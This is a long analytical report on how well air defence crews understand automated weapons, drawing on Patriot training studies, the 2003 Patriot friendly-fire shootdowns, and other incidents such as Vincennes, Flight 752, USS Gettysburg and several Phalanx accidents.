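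Army air defenders face the largest air and missile defence fight in American history, according to *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* (Aviation Week, 2026). Such heavy use could improve or weaken operators' understanding of the system. Crews get real engagements to learn from, but they may lose the quiet hours in which soldiers have taught themselves the system, and units at home may again lose their best operators to units that are deploying.

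The Army also planned to merge air and missile defence roles into a new job specialty from 1 October 2026, and hoped to recruit about 300 soldiers for it beforehand (Terrill, 2026, *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS*). A broader specialty might keep experienced people in air defence for longer, or spread their knowledge over more systems. Neither report measures how well crews understand their equipment.

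### What Patriot soldiers say they lack

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) came closest to a direct measurement in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. They interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including 15 operators with an average of 2.9 years' experience on the system and 8 trainers with an average of 13. Each soldier ranked eight problems by how much harm they could do to a mission, from 8 for the most harmful to 1 for the least, so a problem ranked at random would average 4.5. The results leave out three of the soldiers.

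| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failure to grasp and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
| Fixing on one thing and missing others | 4.8 |
| Losing track of which mode the system is in | 4.3 |
| Identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Accepting the system's advice uncritically | 3.0 |
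| Doing two people's jobs at once | 2.8 |

At least half the soldiers put incomplete understanding at the very top. When Drzymala and colleagues asked which single skill would help most, 8 of the 31 answers were about knowing the system, more than any other skill received. Another 6 were about learning and remembering, which soldiers linked to the large amount of reading the job required.

According to the interviews, operators had taught themselves much of what they knew, especially on deployments, when they had both time and access to the equipment. Formal training concentrated on procedures. A soldier might know which on-screen tabs to change after a certain message without knowing what the change did to the system.

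The low score for uncritical acceptance should be read with caution, because a soldier can sincerely intend to question the computer and still not know what to ask. Most soldiers said the Army had warned them so often about trusting the machine that they would not just go along with it. The warrant officers who specialise in the system's technical side were more worried. Drzymala and colleagues suspect that people who know Patriot better see more ways to trust it too much, though their groups were too small for a statistical test.

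The study collected soldiers' opinions about which problems would do harm, but did not test what they knew. The soldiers could also rank only the eight problems on the cards, which the researchers had based partly on Hawley's work.

### The Navy's different habits

The US Navy ran Aegis, a similar system, differently from how the Army ran Patriot. Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare the two to show how an organisation can make its people trust a computer more or less. The Army relied on automatic mode, drills and two people in a shelter. The Navy assigned several sailors to a track, warned them about faulty equipment and, in its 1991 manual, called their training "a never-ending process".

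This comparison is based on manuals, doctrine and accident reports, which show what each service wanted from its crews but do not establish whether sailors actually understood Aegis better than soldiers understood Patriot. A large team also fits on a cruiser but not in a truck-mounted shelter.

However, sceptical crews can reject good information as well as bad. On the *Vincennes*, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a military one descending.

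The Navy responded with more than ten years of research. According to Hawley and Mares, the Navy concluded that operators need deep technical and tactical knowledge to understand a situation well enough to make good decisions, and that marginally skilled operators cannot reach that understanding however good their equipment is. It also decided to train whole teams and teach them to handle situations that drills do not cover. The Army borrowed part of this approach in the 2006 trial, when it added a coordination centre to the Patriot battalion that resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. Hawley took this as an admission that two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone.

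### One weapon and a small group of authors

Most of this evidence concerns one American weapon, and much of it comes from Hawley and his co-authors. Cobb and colleagues rely heavily on his work, and two members of Cobb's group also took part in the 2019 interviews. A reader could reasonably suspect that the apparent consensus is one man's view repeated.

The Army's board of inquiry, the Defense Science Board and the Pentagon's test office all criticised the training, and none of them answered to Hawley, so the criticism does not rest on his word alone. The account of what happened inside the Army is less certain, because Hawley is the main witness for the claims that developers expected operators to catch errors and that officials played down bad results. He is well placed to know, and he criticises his own profession along with everyone else, but other participants might remember it differently.

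There is little evidence from other countries. The Israeli figures show longer preparation for officers and stricter testing, but not what the crews knew. Hawley and colleagues say that neither the Israelis nor the air traffic controllers necessarily have the right answer.

None of these studies covers the crews of close-in guns. Some of the same causes probably apply to them, since a ship's gun hardly ever fires at a real attacker and its crew sees few of its mistakes. But Phalanx has far fewer rules than Patriot, so a sailor could learn its tests of speed and direction, its blocked sectors and its modes much faster than a soldier could learn Patriot's tables. We cannot tell from the evidence about Patriot whether navies teach them well.

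### How much understanding is enough

One could reasonably object that operators do not need to be engineers. Drivers manage without knowing how an engine works, and nobody could teach every Patriot operator all of the system's software.

The critics largely agree. Drawing on the researchers John Lee and Katrina See, Hawley and colleagues say that training for imperfect automation should cover how reliable the system is, what causes its errors, and which situations make them more likely. For Patriot, that could mean knowing when the system is likely to label a friendly jet as a missile, which an operator can learn without seeing the code.

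Operators still need to understand their system better than a driver needs to understand a car, because a driver can see the road and notice if the car drifts, while a Patriot operator sees the sky only through the computer he is supposed to check. That is why Hawley says operators often need deep knowledge of how the control logic determines what the system does. The soldiers interviewed in 2019 also wanted to know why the system behaved as it did, and Drzymala and colleagues thought teaching this would help more than further lessons in procedure.

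The aim is for operators to trust the computer in situations it handles well, doubt it in others, and tell which is which within a minute or less. Hawley and colleagues admit that even well-prepared operators may not be able to do this.

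## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two Patriot units had to make that judgement in the first two weeks of the invasion of Iraq, and both fired on friendly jets. One unit killed both crew members of a British Tornado, and the other killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The two cases went wrong in different ways, and the fact about Patriot that someone needed to know is much easier to identify in the second.

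### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence puts the loss of the Tornado at 23:48 on 22 March 2003, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) mistakenly gives the date as 24 March.

The battery's crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons by a former Pentagon official, the crew were using older equipment than they had trained on, and it could not exchange data with the newer equipment of the battalion they had just joined. The British inquiry instead attributes the battery's isolation to communications equipment that was still in transit.

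A little over an hour before the shootdown, a US sergeant threw a grenade into a command tent at a nearby base. The battery sent soldiers to guard its perimeter, which left two enlisted soldiers and a 22-year-old second lieutenant in the control shelter. The lieutenant, who was fresh out of training, had to decide whether to fire.

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the radar picked up the second of two Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base. The jet had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. An aircraft in level flight looks nothing like a ballistic missile, which follows an arc, but a jet descending towards a runway follows a path much like that of an anti-radiation missile descending towards a radar. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to fit the Tornado, so the screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation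 missile heading straight for the battery.

The battery's IFF query received no reply. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 equipment before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the British board found no firm evidence that the set replied to any query during the mission. It thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and some failures of that kind gave no warning in the cockpit. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the missile label and the engagement. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The board faulted the battery for this, although the codes would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set.

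According to *Army of None*, the lieutenant tried to check the label by asking other Patriot units over the radio whether they saw the missile too. None did, but their radars may have been in the wrong place to see it, so she learned little from the answer. The British board reports that there was a minute to decide. Hawley wrote in 2007 that there were less than ten seconds, but the board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses in both countries, and ten seconds would leave hardly any time for a round of radio calls. She decided to fire, and the Patriot missile killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and Dave Williams instantly.

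### What the lieutenant could have known

The board believed that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It was therefore useful to know that a jet coming in to land can briefly meet the missile criteria, and that the computer may then correct the label. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board called this crew "fully trained", but their training had covered generic threats, not those Iraq posed, and had not taught them how to recognise a false alarm.

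Waiting would still have been risky, because a real missile could have destroyed the battery's radar and perhaps killed the people beside it. Knowing that Patriot sometimes mislabels jets would have given the lieutenant a reason to hesitate, but to judge whether this track was a mislabelled jet, she also needed to know which friendly aircraft were returning.

The board named eight contributory factors. The last column below is an inference from its account and not one of its findings.

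| Factor | What went wrong | Could better knowledge of Patriot have made up for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile criteria | Too broad for the known Iraqi threat | Partly, by giving a reason to doubt the label |
| Self-defence rules | Did not stop a crew firing at a mislabelled aircraft | Partly, by giving a reason to wait |
| Firing doctrine and training | Stressed speed and trust, neglected false alarms | Yes |
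| Battery working alone | Crew lacked the wider air picture | No |
| Battery's IFF procedures | Mode 1 codes missing | Perhaps, if the crew had realised what they lacked |
| Tornado's IFF | Failed without the aircrew knowing | No |
| Routes and airspace control | Planners did not allow for where the batteries were | No |
| Instructions to aircrew | Misleading on flying without IFF | No |

The Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crew had understood their system better. It would almost certainly have survived with a working transponder, and probably with tighter criteria or a different route home, none of which depended on the lieutenant. The case is therefore weaker evidence for the knowledge gap than its fame suggests.

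US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower explanation. It concluded that the transponder failure led Patriot to misidentify the jet, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Its investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. On the same day, a British defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

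The explanation that other Patriot crews heard mattered, because they could learn nothing about their own computer from a broken transponder. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with a Patriot battalion before and during the invasion. In Riggs (2004), *Blue On Blue*, he recalls that the battalion's Echo Battery first heard that the dead airmen were at fault. Ten days later Echo Battery fired at the F/A-18.

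### A safeguard with a gap in it

The Army changed its procedures within days. According to *Army of None*, it ordered batteries to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles, because Patriot could mistake aircraft for them. It left automatic mode on for ballistic missiles, which give less warning. It also had crews keep their launchers on standby. The only step a crew then had to take before Patriot fired at a ballistic missile was to bring the launchers to ready, which did not look like a decision to fire.

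Pilots were also nervous. On 24 March a US F-16 pilot believed that a Patriot radar had targeted him, so he fired a missile at the battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. According to Government Executive, the crew had left the system to run automatically while they took cover.

### The F/A-18

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another Navy pilot were flying back from central Iraq to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Patriot batteries below them were supporting the advance on Baghdad. The batteries stood in a line along the main highway instead of being spread out across an area as usual, and their radars may have interfered with one another.

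The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, based on a summary that Central Command released. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and battalion headquarters entered it as a missile track. Seconds later Echo Battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the others more believable, until all three crews were "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. But if interference between the radars produced the track, their agreement was poor evidence, because the same fault could have misled them all.

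According to Hawley, the tactical director, the officer running the battle at battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and there was already a ballistic missile track, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself, and two PAC-3 missiles left the battery.

There was no ballistic missile, so the ground computer steered the interceptors towards empty sky. Near the end of the flight, their seekers searched for a missile and found White's jet, which in Hawley's words was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time". According to *Army of None*, White's IFF was working and the radar showed his jet as an aircraft. That did not protect him, because the battery was engaging a different track, which had no transponder to answer a query. White saw the launch, reported it by radio and tried to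 turn away. His father told reporters that the missiles struck less than ten seconds later, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

Central Command gives a different account in its summary, which says that the crews mistook the jet itself for a missile but does not explain how. Hawley's articles from 2007 and 2011 also describe a misclassified F/A-18, while his 2017 account includes the false track. Riggs's sources partly support Central Command's version. They say that another battery's screen first showed the second F/A-18 as an unknown, then suddenly as a ballistic missile. The false track fits better with the jet's working IFF and with the false tracks that the battalion had already been seeing for weeks. Investigators may never have been able to settle the matter because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

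### Would knowing the rule have saved the pilot?

According to Hawley, the tactical director did not know, or had forgotten, what his order would do in automatic mode. Of all the gaps in knowledge in the two cases, this one led most directly to a death. Anyone could have learned what the order would do in a minute, since it involved no secret criteria and applying it required no knowledge of aircraft or enemy missiles.

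Ordinary training could hardly have closed this gap. The Army had introduced the combination of standby launchers and automatic mode only days before, in the middle of a war, and the director had to remember what it meant with a missile apparently seconds from impact. Hawley does not claim to know whether the director never knew the rule or forgot it under pressure. More training would help an officer who does not know the rule, but a tired officer can forget a rule he knows well, so he needs a control that does only what its name suggests.

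A more serious difficulty is that the officers may have meant to fire. In the passage NBC News quotes, Central Command says headquarters staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and broke the proper procedure for bringing the battery to launch status. If they did mean to fire, a better understanding of the modes would only have changed the wording of the order, and White's life would have depended on whether somebody doubted the track.

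Riggs and his colleagues had reasons to doubt the Patriot system. In the weeks before the invasion, they had watched false missile tracks appear on the battalion's screens in Kuwait. Once, an employee of Raytheon, now part of RTX, threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told reporters that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon, whose trainer on site could not make the system reproduce the false tracks for practice. *Army of None* calls the interference "novel and unexpected". That may be true of its cause, but the battalion's soldiers had been seeing false tracks for weeks.

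A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the war as well. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper by a Major Douglas for the Army's air defence school, says that units in Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia did not share what they learned about such anomalies. It also says that soldiers generally had "minimal" knowledge of Patriot's start-up tables and of how the entries in them affect an air battle.

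Knowing that false tracks existed was not enough to recognise one. Riggs's sources say that this track looked unlike any of the earlier ones. It had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on Echo Battery, and its symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking it. The crew could have opened a page of data that included the target's speed, but nobody did before the missiles launched. The speed would have revealed the mistake if the track was a real jet, as one account has it, but a false track might have shown a plausible speed for a missile.

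Riggs's report describes two other episodes that allow a rough comparison, because the crews held their fire. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery was ordered to launch at the second F/A-18 after its screen showed the jet as a missile. Its officers had more time, so they studied the flight data and did not fire. The next day, Echo Battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to shoot, but no longer trusted the system enough to do so.

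Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, since the reporters had left Echo Battery by then. If they are accurate, Alpha was saved mainly by having time to look, and Echo by fresh experience of the system's failures. But Echo's new scepticism was hardly a skill, because a crew that distrusts everything on the screen will also hold its fire when one of the fifteen missiles is real.

### The dispute over a reprimand

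The Army's board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director. According to Hawley, the board faulted him for not aborting the missiles after launch, because it thought he had enough evidence by then to do so.

Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias, in which people who know how an event ended overestimate what others could have seen at the time. He adds that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. He has never believed that the crew who fired knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

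Hawley's argument is stronger than the board's. The board is right that Patriot allows an abort, and that an abort was the last chance to save the pilot. But if White's father had the timing right, the director had only seconds to grasp that the missiles were on their way, reject a track that two batteries had confirmed, and get an order to the crew. If he had not expected a launch at all, he would have lost part of that time working out what had happened.

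In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings, but she did not know its outcome. *Army of None* says investigators found nobody at fault in either shootdown. Hawley's story could still be true, because commanders can reject a board's recommendation. Dennis White, the pilot's father and a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

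### Two mistakes in eleven

US Patriot units fired on eleven targets during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly jets, so 18% of the engagements were friendly fire. The Army Research Laboratory's assessment called this rate unacceptable. *Army of None* gives a rate of 25% because it also counts the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.

Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine missiles, according to the public summary of the Defense Science Board's secret report (2005). The Board describes this as a ratio of 4,000 to 1, though it is closer to 4,600 to 1. With about 60 batteries watching, there were millions of occasions on which a battery might observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen sooner or later.

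Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, so the risk to any one flight was low, but nearly one in five of its engagements was a mistake. That rate was high partly because Iraq fired so few missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up 0.2% of engagements.

The Board judged the missile defence itself "a substantial success", counting eight of the nine interceptions as certain and the ninth as probable. It also named three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, air defence systems did not share their information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Third, Patriot's largely automatic operation, including its software and displays, was poorly suited to this war, and the Board wanted operators to have more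 control.

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory focused on the decisions that had led to the night's events more than on the events themselves. It traced the shootdowns to designers who automated whatever they could and left operators to handle the rest, and to crews who then relied on the machine too much. Like the Board, it wanted operators to make the real decision to fire, but it considered their expertise just as important. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley recalls being mildly surprised that every design change meant to strengthen the operator's control required more training.

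The British board made 12 recommendations, and most of those the Ministry of Defence published concern aircraft, airspace planning and liaison with the Americans. The commander who reviewed them also recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's IFF could fail. With either, Main and Williams might have learned that Patriot could not recognise their aircraft.

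### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force first withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for crews to ask permission, so the rule more or less took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. According to The National Interest's *Fact*, commanders also barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable.

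In July 2003 Government Executive reported on an Army briefing that recommended running the systems manually and making every effort to avoid batteries working alone. It noted that operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

The U.S. Army then changed the equipment. Its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for battalion headquarters and software that identifies and classifies objects better. The Army also replaced the improvised use of standby with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. The tactical director would no longer need to remember which mode turns a preparation into a launch, but a lieutenant could still consent to an engagement because the system had mislabelled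 the target.

Hawley wrote in 2017 that the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right. Batteries' decisions got more oversight, and the Air Force still held the authority to fire, but the same kinds of mistake were still appearing in software tests.

There is little later evidence. In *Army of None*, Hawley says that Patriot crews train in a "sham environment" too easy to reveal how good they are. He blames the Army's practice of judging commanders by how many trained crews they keep ready, because a commander who makes the exercises harder may miss his target. This is one expert's opinion from 2018, and no public test since then gives an error rate for Patriot crews.

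A friendly-fire incident in Kuwait cannot yet count as a repeat of 2003, because its cause is unconfirmed. Most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot, but unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The governments involved had not explained the incident when New Lines Magazine published *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* in 2026. *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, a Defense.info opinion article about that year's fighting, argues that batteries and national forces waste missiles and risk hitting friendly aircraft when they cannot share their radar tracks in real time. The Defense Science Board made much the same complaint about Patriot in 2005.

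## Other shootdowns and close-in weapon accidents

The 2003 cases all involve the same weapon and the same army. The table covers eight other incidents, from 1987 to 2026, to check whether crews elsewhere have made fatal or near-fatal mistakes because they did not understand their equipment. "Shown" means that an official inquiry described someone at a console who lacked knowledge he needed to judge the system's output, and that this contributed to the accident. "Possible" means that the public accounts are consistent with such a gap in knowledge but also with other explanations. The verdicts are inferences, because the inquiries did not frame the question this way.

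| Incident | Weapon | Outcome | Was a knowledge gap a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Stark*, 1987 | Phalanx | Gun did not fire; two missiles hit the ship | Possible |
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Aegis | Airliner destroyed, 290 dead | Mainly another cause; gap possible |
| USS *Missouri*, 1991 | Phalanx on USS *Jarrett* | Rounds hit a friendly battleship | Possible |
| *Yugiri*, 1996 | Phalanx | US jet destroyed, crew survived | Possible |
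| Lohatla, 2007 | Oerlikon 35-millimetre gun | Nine soldiers dead | Another cause, probably mechanical |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Tor-M1 | Airliner destroyed, 176 dead | Shown, if Iran's account is right |
| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Aegis | US jet destroyed, crew survived | Shown, among several causes |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Unconfirmed | Three US jets destroyed, crews survived | Unknown |

### Close-in guns

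On 25 February 1991 the battleship *Missouri* was shelling Iraqi troops in Kuwait when the Iraqis fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at her. The ship released flares and chaff (metallised strips that produce false radar echoes). According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, the decoys confused the missile's guidance, and the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot the missile down after it had crossed close behind the battleship.

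That short official account leaves out the friendly fire. A later Pentagon report on depleted uranium in the Gulf War describes it briefly. The frigate *Jarrett*, a few miles away, had its Phalanx in automatic mode. The gun locked on to *Missouri*'s chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the battleship. Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* gives the same account but qualifies it with "allegedly". The War Zone, a defence news site, reports that *Jarrett* did not fire its Phalanx at the missile, which was out of range. The two versions are compatible, since a gun can fire at nearby chaff without firing at a distant missile.

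*Jarrett*'s crew needed to know that the gun might treat a friendly ship's decoys as a target, and that it did not check what was behind them. They could then have blocked it from firing into the sector where *Missouri* was, though this would have left a gap in their own defence. They may have known all this and accepted the risk with missiles in the air, but the public record does not establish whether they did.

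The *Yugiri* accident happened in good weather during an exercise on 4 June 1996, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. A US Navy A-6 Intruder was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer so that the ship's crew could practise with their Phalanx. According to *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* (Newdick, 2021), the crew was supposed to identify the jet first, then find and engage the target behind it. The gun hit the jet instead. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from the *Yugiri* picked them up.

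American officials said the target was 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese defence official said the tow cable was 100 metres long. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, or about 175 metres per second, a target on a 100-metre cable would have passed any given point 0.6 seconds after the jet, and one 2.5 miles back would have passed more than 20 seconds after it. The crew would have needed very exact control over which object the gun targeted if the cable was short, but only had to wait for the jet to pass if it was long.

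The first explanation was a mechanical failure in the Phalanx, but investigators later settled on human error. By the usual account of their finding, an officer gave the order to fire before the jet had left the gun's engagement area. He may have misjudged the moment, or he may not have realised that the gun would target the jet if it was still in range. The term "human error" covers both mistakes, but only the second would be a gap in his understanding of the weapon.

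A crew can also keep a gun from firing when it should. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the US frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Her captain, Glenn Brindel, said he had kept the ship's Phalanx gun in manual mode so that it would not fire on friendly aircraft or ships in crowded waters, and could not switch it to automatic in time. Industry sources cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* questioned his reasoning, saying a crew could program the system in either mode. Other sources in the article said the gun's radar should have sounded an alarm even in manual.

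If the first objection is right, Brindel gave up the automatic defence for protection he could have had through other settings. That would be a clear gap in his knowledge. But the sources were anonymous, and people in the industry had an interest in defending the gun. Brindel's worry was also sound, as *Jarrett*'s rounds showed four years later.

According to the U.S. Naval Institute's account, the Iraqi pilot fired the first missile at 21:07 from 22.5 nautical miles away. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers that distance in about 2 minutes 20 seconds, so the crew had little time to respond, but perhaps enough. A lookout saw the launch, but the crew first took it for something on the surface, and nobody could find the captain when the watch called for him. Knowing their gun's modes would have been little use to them because they had not recognised the attack, and they were still radioing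 the pilot to ask who he was when he fired the second missile.

The deadliest of the gun accidents probably has the least to do with the operator's understanding. On 12 October 2007, at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla, a computerised Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun with twin 35-millimetre barrels killed nine soldiers during a live-fire exercise. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported the next day that the gun was believed to have jammed. An officer went forward to help the gunner clear it, another shell went off, and some of the ammunition in the magazines exploded. The gun then swung through a full circle, firing until it had emptied both 250-round magazines. The officer tried to shut it down but could not.

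Hosken and colleagues blamed a "computer gremlin", and the accident has since often been cited as an example of a robot weapon out of control. Nothing in their report suggests that the gun had classified anybody as a target. Before the board of inquiry had met, an army spokesman said he assumed the problem was mechanical. If he was right, the gun fired without a decision by any person or software, and understanding its targeting rules would not have helped the crew.

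### *Vincennes*: a correct computer and a mistaken crew

Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who believed incorrect information from their computer, the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* reached the wrong conclusion in 1988 even though their computer's information was correct.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later *Vincennes* fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with the data Aegis had recorded. Shortly before the launch, the crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet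 at 380 knots and replying to IFF queries with a civilian code.

Fogarty attributed the false reports of a descent mainly to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. Once someone had announced an F-14, others interpreted new information to fit that belief. To correct the false reports, someone had to look at the altitude again and say aloud that it was rising. Knowing how Aegis classified tracks would not have helped, because the error did not come from Aegis.

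The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude. An operator had to read it as a number on a small screen and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

Two details suggest a gap in understanding, though. One concerns the F-14 label. An operator reported a military IFF code that the airliner never sent. Investigators thought he had selected the airliner's track but left the IFF equipment set to the range of Bandar Abbas, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The range setting did not move with the track, and an operator who forgot this, or never knew it, would attribute one aircraft's reply to another.

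The other explanation involves track numbers. *Vincennes* and a nearby frigate had each given the airliner a number, and the computers kept the frigate's. Later analysts have suggested that the number *Vincennes* first used was then reassigned to a distant US jet that was descending. A crew member who asked about the old number could have received the jet's altitude instead of the airliner's. This would explain the reported descent without anyone having distorted the data under stress, and it would make the case a much better example of a knowledge gap. But it is a reconstruction, and it depends on a coincidence that Fogarty's explanation does not require.

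The frigate's captain had watched the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. His ship was less advanced, but he was not in a gunfight.

### Flight 752: a radar that pointed the wrong way

Early on 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and its air defence crews were expecting the US to retaliate. Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran a few hours later. A Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range missile system on a tracked vehicle, fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people on board.

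Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board said in its final report, published in March 2021, that the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign its direction reference, so every bearing on the screen was wrong by about 105 degrees. The operator saw a target to the south-west, at a bearing of 250 degrees, flying north-east on a course of 52 degrees. The target was actually to the south-east, at about 145 degrees, and flying north-west. An airliner that had just left Tehran's main airport would be there, but the screen showed the target coming from a direction where no departing airliner should have been.

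The operator tried to report the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He was under orders not to fire without permission. He fired anyway, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and launched a second missile about 30 seconds later.

On this account, the operator did not know that morning that his display was rotated. This knowledge gap differs from the one in the Patriot cases, because he could have known every rule in the software and still misread the screen. The remedy would have been a checklist, or a warning on the screen after each move.

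The misalignment only partly explains the shootdown. Rotating the picture changes a target's apparent bearing and course but not its height, speed or rate of climb. The airliner was climbing steadily and had reached about 8,000 feet above sea level, which is odd for a cruise missile about to strike. An operator who understood how missiles fly had reason to doubt that it was one. If he had obeyed the order to wait, he would not have fired, whether or not he had doubts.

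Canada, which lost 55 citizens, had its own forensic team review the evidence. The team reported in June 2021 that it had found no sign of a premeditated attack. It blamed Iran's civil and military authorities for leaving the airspace open and for poor control over the missile unit, and criticised Iran for offering so little evidence for its technical account. This criticism is serious because the claim that the radar was misaligned comes from Iran, whose own forces shot down the aircraft.

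Both investigations describe an operator who chose to fire. If they are right, the weapon was not in automatic mode, but Iran has not released the recordings or settings that would confirm this.

### *Gettysburg*: several failures in one night

The US Navy's investigation of the cruiser *Gettysburg* is the best recent evidence, although censors removed many of its conclusions before it was published in December 2025. The ship was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and her escorts in the Red Sea. On the evening of 21 December 2024, the carrier's jets attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Americans had expected.

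At about the time the jets began to return, the cruiser's combat information centre was changing shifts, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). A helicopter was landing on the ship, which forced the crew to reduce the main radar's coverage. The ship's IFF and the radar of the E-2D aircraft watching the area from above both malfunctioned. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

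At 23:25 GMT *Gettysburg* fired the first of two missiles. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the second jet's pilot switched on his afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle while the other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the strike group, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*.

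Equipment had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. The IFF intermittently showed old replies, failed to display replies to the encrypted query now in use, or failed to match replies to the right tracks. A Navy official told reporters that the underlying software problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failure contributed is therefore misleading, unless it means only that nothing fired by itself.

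The ships had trained together very little. Before the deployment, a lack of tankers on the US East Coast cut their planned joint exercise from ten days to two. *Gettysburg* then spent only 7 of the 45 days before the accident with the strike group. One official told investigators that they never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists this lack of joint training first among the causes, followed by sailors' failure to challenge mistakes and a lack of cohesion across the group. The official summary does not mention the faulty equipment.

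This training would have taught *Gettysburg*'s crew how the carrier's jets left and returned, and whom to call about a doubtful track, but little about how Aegis makes decisions. The crew had also taken no part in planning the strike, and members of the watch did not understand its timing or how the aircraft would return.

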